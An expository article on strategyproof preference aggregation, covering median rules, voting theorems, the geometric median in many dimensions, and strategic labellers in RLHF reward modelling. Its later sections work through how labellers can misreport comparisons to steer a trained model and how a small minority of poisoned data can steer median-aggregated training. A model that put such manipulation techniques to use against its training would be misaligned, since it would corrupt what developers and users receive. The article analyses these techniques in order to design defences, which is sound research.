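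Suppose that raising the target from $t$ to $t'$ lowers the score from $a$ to $a'$. Since $a$ is at least as near to $t$ as $a'$ is, $t$ lies at or above the midpoint of $a$ and $a'$. Since $a'$ is at least as near to $t'$ as $a$ is, $t'$ lies at or below that midpoint. Then $t'$ can't be larger than $t$, which contradicts the assumption that the target rose. So the score never falls when the report rises, which is monotonicity.

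The same reasoning shows that the earlier argument doesn't need to assume continuity. If $A$ has a gap anywhere on the scale, then a range of targets near one edge of the gap share the same nearest point in $A$, and changing the report within that range doesn't change the score. If a rule is both strategyproof and strictly responsive, $A$ can therefore have no gaps, so every rater can reach every score and always gets exactly their own target. This is impossible when two raters have different targets, so no rule on a continuous scale with at least two raters can be both strictly responsive and strategyproof.

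In *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011) prove the monotonicity result for raters who care only about how far the result is from their preferred value, and describe every strategyproof rule for such raters. Some of these rules are discontinuous. For example, a platform can round the median to the nearest whole star and still give nobody a reason to lie.

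The jumps are safe only if raters mind overshooting and undershooting equally. Suppose the platform can show only 2.5 or 7.5, and a single rater has a target of 3.75 but would rather the score be too high than too low. This rater lies to get 7.5. Economists call a rater's preferences single-peaked if the rater likes the score less the further it moves from the target in either direction, even if the rater minds one direction more. Jennings and colleagues show that any rule that is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences is monotone and continuous.

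So strategyproofness requires monotonicity here, and the linear model that lowered $a$'s score when a rater preferred $a$ only added a second reason to lie. To make the model strategyproof, a designer has to give up strict responsiveness.

### Moulin's generalised medians

The median isn't the only rule that survives. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, found all the strategyproof rules that treat raters alike and use only their targets. With $n$ raters, every such rule has the form

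$$\text{score} = \text{median}(r_1, \dots, r_n, \alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n)$$

where the $r_i$ are the reports and the $\alpha_k$ are $n+1$ extra votes that the designer fixes in advance. The literature calls them phantom voters.

Each extra vote $\alpha_k$ is the final score when $k$ raters report 10 and the rest report 0. The designer needs to choose only these scores, because under a rule of this kind any rater who reports more than the final score could report 10 instead without changing it, and any rater who reports less could report 0. The formula determines the score in all other cases. With five raters there are six numbers to choose, and different choices give very different rules.

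| Fixed votes | Score for 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | Score for 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10 (the ordinary median) | 5 | 10 |
| 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 (the highest report) | 9 | 10 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (evenly spaced) | 5 | 6 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (a constant) | 4 | 4 |
| None: the ordinary mean | 5 | 6 |

*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that the rule with evenly spaced votes approximates the mean and equals it on a polarised crowd. Jennings and colleagues prove that it is the only strategyproof rule that is proportional, meaning that if everyone votes at one extreme or the other, the score matches the share of votes at the top. The rule also gives the same score as a mean whose raters have all exaggerated as far as it helps them. In the example with four targets of 7 and one of 0, both come to 7, but the evenly spaced rule gets there from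 honest reports, so the platform still learns what people wanted.

Evenly spaced votes also reduce a weakness of the ordinary median. If two raters report 0 and two report 10, a fifth rater can set the median anywhere from 0 to 10. That rater has no reason to lie, but only because they already control the result completely. With evenly spaced votes, they can set it only between 4 and 6. The regularised median of Allouah and colleagues, which pulls scores towards zero, belongs to the same family of methods.

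The usual convention for an even number of raters, averaging the two middle reports, falls outside the family. With targets of 2, 3, 5 and 6, most software would return 4. The rater at 5 can then raise the score to 4.5 by reporting 6 or more, because exaggeration can move a mean, even a mean of two reports. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the same flaw and credit Moulin with the repair, adding a fixed vote. A fixed vote at 0 makes the score 3, the lower of the two middle reports.

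*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) extends Moulin's theorem to any subset of the real line, which includes five-star scales. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates a more general version of the theorem, in which the rule may depend on who gave which report. A platform might want such a rule if it trusts some accounts more than others.

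The rules also prevent any group of raters from coordinating false reports so that every member gains. But the theorem assumes a fixed set of raters. If the rater at 6 opens two fake accounts and reports 10 from both, the seven reports are 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 10, and the ordinary median moves from 5 to 6, the value that rater wants.

### Choosing among three or more options

Scores lie on a line, so it is reasonable to assume that raters like a score less the further it is from their target. Other kinds of options may not lie on a line. Balinski and Laraki cite an example from Condorcet in which 60 judges rank three competitors. By majority, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Whichever competitor wins, most judges would have preferred one of the others.

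This cycle could not occur if the three competitors could be placed on a line so that every judge's liking decreased with distance on either side of a favourite. When some option beats every other by majority, choosing it is strategyproof. Suppose $a$ wins and a rater would prefer $b$. The majority that put $a$ above $b$ doesn't include this rater, so the rater can't undo that majority by reporting something different.

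Without such a restriction, raters may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that if there are three or more options, and each can win under some set of rankings, the only strategyproof rule is to let one fixed person decide. Gibbard's version covers ballots of any kind, including grades.

Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that, when raters may hold any ranking without ties, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it is strongly monotone. A rule is strongly monotone if a winning option $a$ still wins after some raters change their rankings, as long as nobody moves an option from below $a$ to above it. Ordinary monotonicity is weaker because it requires this only when raters raise $a$ and keep the other options in the same order.

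Both halves of the equivalence are short.

- Suppose a strategyproof rule chose $a$ before one rater made such a change and $b$ after it. The rater must have ranked $a$ above $b$ before, since otherwise the new ranking would have been a profitable lie. The change left $b$ below $a$, so the rater would now gain by reporting the old ranking, which strategyproofness forbids.
- Suppose instead that a strongly monotone rule rewards a lie: the honest ranking produces $a$, and the lie produces $b$, which the rater prefers. Let the rater report $b$ first and $a$ second. Compared with the honest ranking, nothing has overtaken $a$, so $a$ must win. Compared with the lie, nothing has overtaken $b$, so $b$ must win. Both can't be true.

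The Borda count shows the gap between the two kinds of monotonicity. Each rater gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and the highest total wins. Moving an option up a ranking only ever adds to its points and takes points from others, so the count is monotone in the ordinary sense. Balinski and Laraki give another of Condorcet's examples, with 81 judges:

| Ranking, best first | Judges |
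|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1 |
| A, C, B | 1 |

B wins with 109 points to A's 101 and C's 33. The 30 judges in the first row prefer A, and each can take a point from B by ranking C second. If eight do so, A and B tie at 101. A ninth judge can then make A win by telling the same lie, which is enough to violate strategyproofness.

Strong monotonicity fails when the nine judges switch from their false rankings, under which A wins, back to their true ones. None of them moves anything above A, but A loses.

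A judge can exaggerate in the same way under a Borda count. Ranking A, B, C gives A one more point than B, and moving B below C doubles the gap to two. Every such change shifts the Borda totals, just as every changed score shifts a mean. The problem extends beyond elections, because training an AI model on pooled comparisons can amount to a Borda count.

The theorems establish that some profitable lie exists, but not how often raters will find one. The thesis *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* estimated this by simulation for six rules, including the Borda count. Kemeny–Young and Schulze, which both build a ranking from the majority results between pairs of options, resisted random manipulation best.

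### Why two options are different

With only two options, the conflict disappears. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that treats raters alike, treats the options alike and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means that if $a$ is tied or ahead and one rater shifts towards $a$, then $a$ wins outright. This condition resembles strict responsiveness, but majority rule is still strategyproof.

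One reason is that positive responsiveness requires a single vote to matter only at a tie. At 60 to 40, one more vote changes nothing. The other reason is that raters cannot exaggerate. Someone who prefers $a$ has one honest ballot, and it already favours $a$ as much as any ballot can, so the fourth premise fails.

This protection depends on the rater caring only about who wins, and the hundredth rater did not. If a platform converts votes into a margin, the score is continuous again, and raters may want it to land somewhere between the extremes.

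### Majority judgment, and raters who care about rank

Balinski and Laraki propose a method, majority judgment, to keep the median's advantages when there are many options. Raters grade every option in words they all understand, such as "excellent" or "mediocre". An option's overall grade is the median of its grades, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of raters is even. The option with the best median wins. If two options tie, the method removes one median grade from each and compares the medians again.

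The method is strategyproof for raters who want each option's grade to be close to the one they think right. Balinski and Laraki also prove that the only strategyproof rules in their framework are the order functions, which return the highest grade, the second highest, and so on down. This list is shorter than Moulin's because they also require an option's grade to rise whenever every rater's grade for it rises. The rule with evenly spaced votes breaks that requirement, since it gives 6 for the reports 0, 0, 9, 9 and 9 and stays at 6 if all five raters go up by one. The thesis on monotonicity and manipulability drops the requirement and finds that strategyproof rules can then handle polarised raters better.

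Balinski and Laraki also consider raters who may want to push a grade up or down. They add the number of raters who could raise the grade to the number who could lower it. With the targets 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, all five raters can move the mean in either direction, for a total of ten. Only the raters at 2, 3 and 5 can raise the median, and only those at 5, 6 and 9 can lower it, for a total of six. No rule in their framework has a lower worst-case total than the order functions.

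The median has another advantage when nobody knows which way the manipulators want to push the score. At most three of the five raters can move the median in any given direction, whereas all five could raise the score if it were the highest report.

When a platform sorts content by score, raters can also care about which option comes first. Suppose option A has the grades 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and option B has 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. B leads with a median of 6 to A's 5. One rater gave A the 9 and B the 7, so they want A to lead. If they change their grade for B from 7 to 0, B's median falls to 4 and A comes first. The lie moves B's median further from the 7 the rater believes is right, so it benefits a rater who cares about the order but not one who cares about the grade.

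Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule in their framework fully prevents a rater from reversing the order of two options by exaggerating. They also prove that only the order functions, such as the median, always stop a rater who wants to do this from both lowering the leader and raising the runner-up, though the rater may still be able to do one. A rater can raise A's median only if their own grade for A is no higher than that median, and can lower B's median only if their own grade for B is no lower than that median. If B leads, anyone who can do both must have graded B above A, so they don't want to reverse the order. Under a mean, the rater in the example could do both by raising A to 10 and cutting B to 0.

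The critics of majority judgment mostly attack what it does with honest grades. Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *The Majority Judgement voting procedure*, published an early critical evaluation. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, objects that the median lets a rule disregard half of the electorate. His starkest example has 101 voters who give marks out of 20:

| Voters | Mark for A | Mark for B |
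|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A hundred voters prefer A by nine marks each, and one voter prefers B by a single mark. B still wins under the median rule, because its median is 10 and A's is 9. Defenders of the median can't justify this result by saying that majorities sometimes override a minority with stronger feelings, since here the majority has the stronger feelings. The mean would easily choose A because it uses the size of every mark, but this also makes it easy to exploit.

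In another of Laslier's examples, strategic marking changes which candidate has the highest median. The example is a simplified version of the 2000 US presidential election, in which 100 voters give marks out of 20. The 49 supporters of the Democrat, Al Gore, give 6 to Ralph Nader, who stood to Gore's left. The three Nader supporters give Gore only 4, and the 48 supporters of George W. Bush give Gore 2 and Nader 0. The medians are 6 for Nader, 4 for Gore and 0 for Bush, so Nader wins with only three committed supporters, because Gore's supporters marked him honestly and moderately generously. If just two of them cut Nader's mark to 0, Nader's median falls to 0 and Gore wins.

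In *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, Balinski rejects Laslier's account as a "very strange description" of the method and its supposed paradoxes. The arithmetic of the examples is nevertheless easy to check. It is still unclear how often real grades look like this, and invented examples can't settle that question.

For a platform whose raters join and leave, the most troublesome case may be one Laslier adapts from earlier work. Nine friends grade two restaurants, and A wins with a median of "quite good" against "acceptable" for B. Two latecomers then grade A "excellent" and B "very good". A's median stays the same, but B's rises to "good", which ranks above "quite good", so the group goes to B. Majority judgment is monotone for a fixed set of raters, and neither restaurant's median fell when the latecomers joined. The latecomers preferred A and graded honestly, but A would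 have won if they hadn't graded at all.

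## Strategyproofness when a model has many dimensions

A value model usually has many parameters, and a rater may have a target for each. If a platform fits a separate model to each rater, every rater in effect submits a vector, and the platform must combine these vectors into one. Raters have no reason to lie when the platform takes the median of a single score, but "the median" of vectors can mean two things, and only one of them still gives raters no reason to lie.

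Suppose a video recommender has two weights, one for entertainment and one for reliability. Ann wants (0, 0), Ben wants (1000, 0) and Cleo wants (0, 4), and each cares only about the straight-line distance between the outcome and their own target. The platform could average each weight, or take the median of each weight separately (the coordinate-wise median). It could also choose the point with the smallest total distance to the three reports (the geometric median). This is what Cleo can achieve while Ann and Ben stay honest:

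| Cleo's report | Average | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), honest | (333.3, 1.3) | (0, 0) | (1.2, 2.0) |
| (0, 6) | (333.3, 2.0) | (0, 0) | (1.7, 3.0) |
| (−1000, 12) | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Cleo can put the average exactly on her target by lying, and Ann or Ben could do the same for theirs. She can't bring the coordinate-wise median any closer, because Ann and Ben outvote her on reliability and she already has the entertainment weight she wants. She can gain from a moderate lie under the geometric median, where reporting (0, 6) reduces the result's distance from her target from 2.3 to 2.0. The wild lie leaves it 4 away, which is worse for her than reporting honestly.

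### The coordinate-wise median

Squared distance is a sum with one term per weight, so a rater who cares about distance faces a separate one-dimensional problem for each weight. Lying about a weight can't bring it closer to the value the rater wants, and it doesn't affect the other weights.

This argument fails if a rater cares about a combination of weights. Suppose Cleo mainly wants the two weights to add up to 4. If she reports (4, 4), the coordinate-wise median moves to (4, 0), where they do. *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton, 2012) cites a theorem of Border and Jordan that covers such cases. If raters may hold any quadratic preferences, including ones like Cleo's, and there are two or more dimensions, any strategyproof rule that can reach every outcome must let one rater decide.

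*Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (Kim and Roush, 1984) showed that if raters care only about distance, every continuous strategyproof rule in two dimensions that treats them alike takes a generalised median along each of two perpendicular axes. As in Moulin's one-dimensional family, the designer may add fixed votes on each axis.

The designer also has to choose the axes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that rotating the axes changes the result, using the reports (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The usual axes give (1, 1), while diagonal axes give (1.5, 1.5). Both rules are strategyproof. But the features of a learned model often have no natural axes, so the outcome may depend on how a developer happened to write the model down.

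With three or more dimensions, other strategyproof rules exist. Bordes and colleagues describe a family of rules for two raters that Laffond discovered, and some of these rules don't decide each coordinate separately. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) extends the coordinate-wise result to every finite dimension under added conditions. Two of these are that a single report can't move the outcome arbitrarily far, and that shifting every report by the same amount shifts the outcome by that amount.

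With three dimensions, the coordinate-wise median can also produce weights that every rater likes less than the average. Suppose three raters divide a fixed amount of weight among three qualities, and each wants all of it on a different one: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which isn't a weighted average of the proposals. A recommender with these weights would give every video the same score. The average and the geometric median are always weighted averages of the proposals, and both give (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) here. All three raters would prefer that outcome because it is about 0.82 from each rater's target, whereas (0, 0, 0) is 1 from each.

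In two dimensions with an odd number of raters, there is never an outcome that every rater would prefer to the ordinary coordinate-wise median. Kim and Roush showed that in three or more dimensions, no continuous strategyproof rule that treats raters alike has this property. However, Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, proved that the total distance from the raters' targets to the coordinate-wise median is at most $\sqrt{6\sqrt3-8} \approx 1.55$ times the smallest possible total. Jia proved that, with three or more raters, no strategyproof rule that treats them alike has a lower worst-case ratio.

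The coordinate-wise median is also safe only against raters who act alone. If the first two raters in the three-quality example both report (½, ½, 0), the outcome moves there, and each is 0.71 from their target instead of 1. Bordes and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, a rule that can reach every outcome and resists manipulation by groups of raters must be a dictatorship.

### Pulling with unit force

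El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain the geometric median by comparing the outcome to a ring on a table, with a rope running from it to each rater's report. Every rater pulls with the same force, however far away their report is, and the ring stops where the forces cancel. Under the average, raters pull harder the further their reports are from the ring, which is why Ben drags the average so far.

The coordinate-wise median also gives each rater one unit of force, but separately on each axis, so limiting force doesn't by itself determine whether a rule is strategyproof. On a line, a rater can pull only left or right, and an honest report pulls in the right direction. In two dimensions, a rater can pull in any direction, and the result may not move in the direction of the pull, because the other raters' pulls resist movement more in some directions than in others.

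Their three-rater example works like the one above, but with Ben infinitely far away, so his rope is exactly horizontal. Three equal forces cancel only if they are 120° apart, so unless the ring stops at one of the reports, it lies on a line that rises from Ann's report at 60° to the horizontal. Cleo's report only determines where on that line it stops.

If Cleo honestly reports her target, (0, 4), the ring stops at (1.15, 2), which is 2.31 away from it. The point on the line nearest her target is (1.73, 3), which is 2 away, and she can move the ring there by reporting (0, 6). The honest outcome is therefore $2/\sqrt3 \approx 1.15$ times as far from her target as the outcome of her best lie.

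### Why no fixed factor limits the gain

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the geometric median doesn't limit how much a rater can gain by misreporting in two or more dimensions. For any factor, some set of reports lets a rater gain more than that. A rule that isn't fully strategyproof might still be good enough if it guaranteed a limit of 15%.

The proof places equal numbers of raters at $(X, 1)$, $(X, -1)$, $(-X, 1)$ and $(-X, -1)$, with $X$ large. The ropes from the centre are then nearly horizontal. A rope's pull changes direction only when the ring moves sideways to the rope, so the ring resists a small vertical push $X^2$ times as much as a horizontal one. The outcomes that one more rater can reach form an ellipse $X^2$ times as wide as it is high.

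Now choose that rater's target so that an honest report pulls in the direction $(X, 1)$, almost horizontally, while the shortest route from the target to the ellipse is almost vertical, along $(1, X)$. As the number of raters grows, the ratio of the honest distance to the best possible distance approaches

$$\frac{1+X^2}{2X}$$

which is about 5 for $X = 10$ and 50 for $X = 100$. The published proof establishes a quarter of this, which is enough because it also grows without limit.

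These factors are less alarming than they sound because the distances involved are tiny. In the proof, the target is only $V^{-3/2}$ from the honest outcome when there are $V$ other raters. For a million raters that is a billionth, while the closest groups are 2 apart. A rater is unlikely to lie just to make that distance fifty times smaller. If a target is much further from the honest outcome than one rater can move the ring, the factor must be close to 1. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also note that large gains require very precise targets.

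### The limit with many raters

They therefore ask what happens in a large crowd whose reports aren't chosen to make lying profitable. They assume that the other raters' reports are drawn independently from one smooth distribution in at least five dimensions and have a finite average length. A rule is asymptotically $\alpha$-strategyproof if, for any positive margin, however small, the probability that no rater can gain more than a factor of $1+\alpha$ plus that margin by lying approaches 1 as the number of raters grows.

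The value of $\alpha$ depends on how strongly the crowd resists movement in each direction. If $u$ is the unit vector from the geometric median towards a report and $r$ is the distance between them, the matrix

$$H = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{I - uu^{\top}}{r}\right]$$

describes this resistance. The theorem gives

$$\alpha = \mathrm{SKEW}(H) = \max_{x \neq 0} \frac{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert Hx\rVert}{x^{\top}Hx} - 1$$

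which measures how far $H$ can turn a vector away from its original direction. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the greatest resistance to the least. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that in two dimensions

$$\alpha = \frac{1+\Lambda}{2\sqrt{\Lambda}} - 1$$

and Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about matrices, extends this to any number of dimensions. If the crowd resists equally in every direction, $\Lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, so the potential gain vanishes as the crowd grows. With $\Lambda = 4$, the limit on the gain is 25%. With $\Lambda = 100$, honesty could leave the outcome about five times as far away as the best lie.

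Polarisation raises $\Lambda$. If most reports lie far to the left or right and differ little vertically, the ropes are nearly horizontal, so the ring slides easily from side to side.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked this with 500,000 simulated reports from two-dimensional normal distributions, some round and some stretched. They gave 1% of the voting power to a bloc with a single target, picked a target likely to make lying profitable, and searched for the best false report. The bloc gained more from lying as the distribution became more stretched. The theorem predicts this pattern, although it requires five dimensions and the simulation used only two.

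### Would strategic raters flatten the vote?

In the four-group proof, a rater gains by falsely reporting a target closer to the line along which the other reports are spread. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that this could start a vicious cycle. If every rater does it, the reports become flatter than the true targets, which gives everyone a stronger reason to flatten their reports again. Eventually, the result of the vote would depend only on the most polarised dimension.

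The theorem doesn't imply a cycle, because it concerns one rater with an unusual target and assumes that the other reports stay fixed. A cycle would occur only if ordinary raters also gained by flattening, their lies increased others' incentive to lie, and the process didn't settle down early.

All three can be checked in a simplified case with a large symmetrical crowd in two dimensions, where every report is at the same distance from the centre and every target is much further away than one rater can move the outcome. A rater then makes the most progress by multiplying the horizontal part of their pull by $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda = 4$ and the target lies along the diagonal, an ordinary rater gains by pulling in the direction (4, 1) instead of (1, 1), which moves the outcome 17% further towards the target.

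Suppose the true directions are $(2\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$, with the angle $\varphi$ spread evenly around the circle. Honest reports give $\Lambda = 2$. If every rater then best-responds to the previous round of reports, $\Lambda$ doubles each round, to 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the vertical dimension gradually loses its influence. But if half of the raters always report honestly, $\Lambda$ settles at about 3.3.

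The warning is therefore a reasonable conjecture, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues have no data on what real raters do. Whether it comes true depends on how many raters act strategically, whether they can tell which dimension is most polarised, and whether they keep adjusting.

### Rescaling the dimensions

The skewed geometric median is a proposed partial remedy. The designer multiplies every report by a matrix $\Sigma$, finds the geometric median of the results, and then multiplies that median by $\Sigma^{-1}$ to undo the change. This alters how strongly raters can pull in each direction, and aims to make strong preferences harder to express on polarised dimensions and easier to express on the others.

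The method also allows for raters who care more about some dimensions than others. If a rater measures distance as $\lVert S(z-t)\rVert$, where $z$ is the outcome and $t$ is the target, the potential gain vanishes in a large crowd when the resistance matrix of the rescaled rule is proportional to $S^2$. (The theorem as printed has $S^{1/2}$, but a later proof in the same paper uses $S^2$, which is what the formula requires.)

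El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no single rescaling works for two raters with different priorities, because one matrix can't be proportional to two different targets. They leave open whether a suitable $\Sigma$ always exists even for one kind of rater.

For raters who care equally about both dimensions, no choice of $\Sigma$ reduces the largest possible gain in the paper's four-group example. Shrinking the horizontal axis by a factor of $X$ arranges the groups in a square, where the ring moves equally easily in every direction. But returning to the original scale stretches horizontal movements, so the largest possible gain is the same as before.

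### Resisting attackers is a different property

Engineers already use the geometric median to protect machine learning from malicious participants, and for that purpose it has a real guarantee. If honest raters outnumber the attackers, the attackers can't move the outcome arbitrarily far, even if they coordinate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the bound

$$\text{distance moved} \;\le\; \frac{R}{\sqrt{1-(m/h)^2}}$$

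where $h$ is the number of honest raters, $m$ is the number of attackers, and $R$ is the distance from the honest raters' geometric median to the furthest honest report. With 60 honest raters and 40 attackers, the outcome moves by at most $1.34R$. With 51 and 49, the limit is about $3.6R$.

This guarantee assumes that most raters are honest but doesn't give them an incentive to be. Cleo gained from her lie even though one rater out of three can't move the geometric median far. *Strategyproof Learning* similarly argues that defences that discard outliers can silence minorities in a political debate, and that they fail if most raters report strategically.

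A rule can also be strategyproof without resisting attackers. For example, one of Moulin's rules takes the highest report, so on an unlimited scale one malicious rater can make the result as high as they like.

Even the geometric median's resistance to manipulation may not carry over to a trained model. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) studies training in which each data point proposes an update and the geometric median combines the proposals. Attackers can't push any single update arbitrarily far. But in a large enough linear model, a small minority of malicious data can still make training settle on any model the attackers choose, because honest updates point in many directions while the attackers' updates all point in the same one.

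In practice, a system has to infer each rater's vector from their answers. *Strategyproof Learning* limits each person's influence on the global model separately for each parameter, much as the coordinate-wise median does. But its general guarantee applies only when the error in fitting a person's answers splits into separate terms for each parameter. Bradley–Terry comparisons don't meet this condition, because every answer depends on the difference between two scores.

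## Labellers who misreport when AI models are trained on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first fits a reward model to labellers' comparisons of responses, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, and then fine-tunes the language model to write responses with high reward. If two responses have almost equal rewards, a few labels can decide which one the model favours, so a labeller who misreports a few comparisons can change the responses all users receive.

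### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences by Borda count. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite this result as one reason annotators might misreport. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, add that RLHF implicitly combines preferences even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to do so.

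The simplest case shows why. Suppose each response has its own score and labellers compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\theta_b)}} = \sum_{b \ne a} p_{ab}$$

where $p_{ab}$ is the share of labellers who prefer $a$ to $b$. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores must put the responses in the order of their actual wins. That order is the Borda ranking.

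Suppose Condorcet's 81 judges, who gave B 109 Borda points and A 101, labelled every pair of options. The pooled scores would be 1.44 for B, 1.29 for A and 0 for C, so the reward model would favour B, although 41 of the 81 judges prefer A to B. If nine of the judges who rank the options A, B, C claimed to prefer C to B, A would lead B by 0.02, and a policy that maximises reward would switch to A. Every label that compares A with another option would still be accurate, so a developer who checked only those labels would find nothing wrong.

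In practice, developers don't compare every pair equally often, and their reward models share parameters between responses, so the match with the Borda count is only approximate. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it skips the separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that it makes the reward implicit and still pools the labels.

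### One labeller against ten

Some newer methods estimate each labeller's preferences separately and then look for a policy that suits the group. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate two of these methods as well. In their model, each response has several features, each labeller gives every feature a weight, and a response's value to a labeller is the weighted sum of its features.

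Suppose one labeller cares only about warmth and another only about detail. Response $a$ has 0.5 units of each, while $b$ has 0.75 units of warmth and no detail. Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that picks the response with the highest total value, chooses $a$ by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller claims to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, $a$'s reported total falls to 0.5 and $b$ wins. The lie raises that labeller's true value from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the value to the worst-off labeller. The liar only has to appear to be the worst-off labeller under $a$.

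A single liar can do far more damage than this. Their proof becomes concrete with eleven labellers and a maximum weight of 10:

| | Usefulness | Wit | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response $a$ | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Response $b$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| True weights of ten labellers | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the eleventh | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False weights of the eleventh | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone reports honestly, $a$ has a total of 9.9 and $b$ has a total of 0.1. Suppose the eleventh labeller instead claims to love exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. This false report raises $b$'s total to 9.95, so the method picks $b$, and the group gets about 1% of the value it could have had. Making $b$ less witty can bring that share arbitrarily close to zero.

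The attack works because the ten honest labellers use only a tenth of the scale. A developer could stop it by rescaling everyone's weights to the same length, but the first lie would still work. The weights of 1 for warmth and −1 for detail would become 0.71 and −0.71, and $b$ would still beat $a$ by 0.53 to 0.50.

### Why strategyproof training can lose almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ labellers, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves no more than about $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare, however much data it has.

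The proof treats training as an election. Each response has its own feature, so labellers can rank the responses in any order. A strategyproof training method is then also a strategyproof voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem one fixed labeller must decide the result, provided at least three responses can win. For example, suppose the deciding labeller values response $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 0.99, while nine others value $b$ at 1 and $a$ at almost nothing. The method picks $a$, which has a total value of about 1 across the ten labellers, although $b$ has a total value of 9.99.

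Picking the dictator at random doesn't help. Suppose each of the ten labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and little to the others, and one compromise response is worth 0.99 to everybody. Whichever labeller is drawn, the total value is about 1, compared with 9.9 for the compromise. Gibbard showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance can only mix dictators with rules that choose between two fixed responses. To cover the second kind, the proof includes many possible compromises, so a rule with two fixed responses rarely offers the right one.

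This is a worst case, because a dictator does no harm when labellers agree, and real labellers may agree a good deal. The theorem also requires that labellers can never gain even slightly by lying, and that they may rank the responses in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues relax both conditions to get a method that works better.

### The pessimistic median

Their algorithm, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

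1. Estimate each labeller's weights from that labeller's own comparisons, by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that contains the true weights with high probability.
3. Pick one point from every region and take the median of each weight separately. Do this for all possible picks to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the best score.

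The fourth step is pessimism, a common precaution when a developer can't collect more data. It keeps the algorithm from choosing a policy that looks good only because the labels give little information about it.

The guarantees require that each labeller's values be a weighted sum of known features and that labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The average features of the available policies must also fill a box. For example, if the features are warmth and detail, the developer must be able to combine any level of one with any level of the other. This condition excludes the cases behind the $1/k$ result, where making one response more likely makes the others less likely. It also excludes much real writing, since an answer can't be both very short and very thorough.

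In a box, where each feature can vary independently within a fixed range, the best policy sets a feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if the weight is negative, so only the sign of each median weight matters. With unlimited data, the algorithm therefore amounts to a majority vote on whether to raise or lower each feature, and nobody can gain by lying in such a vote.

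With limited data, an estimate can have the wrong sign, and then a lie might help a little. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, and leaving out constant factors,

$$\text{gain from lying} \;\lesssim\; \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

$$\text{welfare lost} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

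Here $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller. The factor $\kappa_i$ is large if the pairs shown to labeller $i$ reveal little about some available policy, and $\kappa^{*}$ is the corresponding factor for the best policy only. Labellers can't influence either factor, because the developer chooses the pairs. The bound on lost welfare holds even if labellers overstate their weights, because overstating a weight without changing its sign only makes the sign easier to estimate.

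The second bound takes many comparisons to satisfy. If the number of labellers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the last term steady, so the total work grows eightfold. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses a data set of language-model responses with 2,387 annotators, about 57 comparisons from each, and 15 features. For this data set, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ alone exceeds 1,200, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

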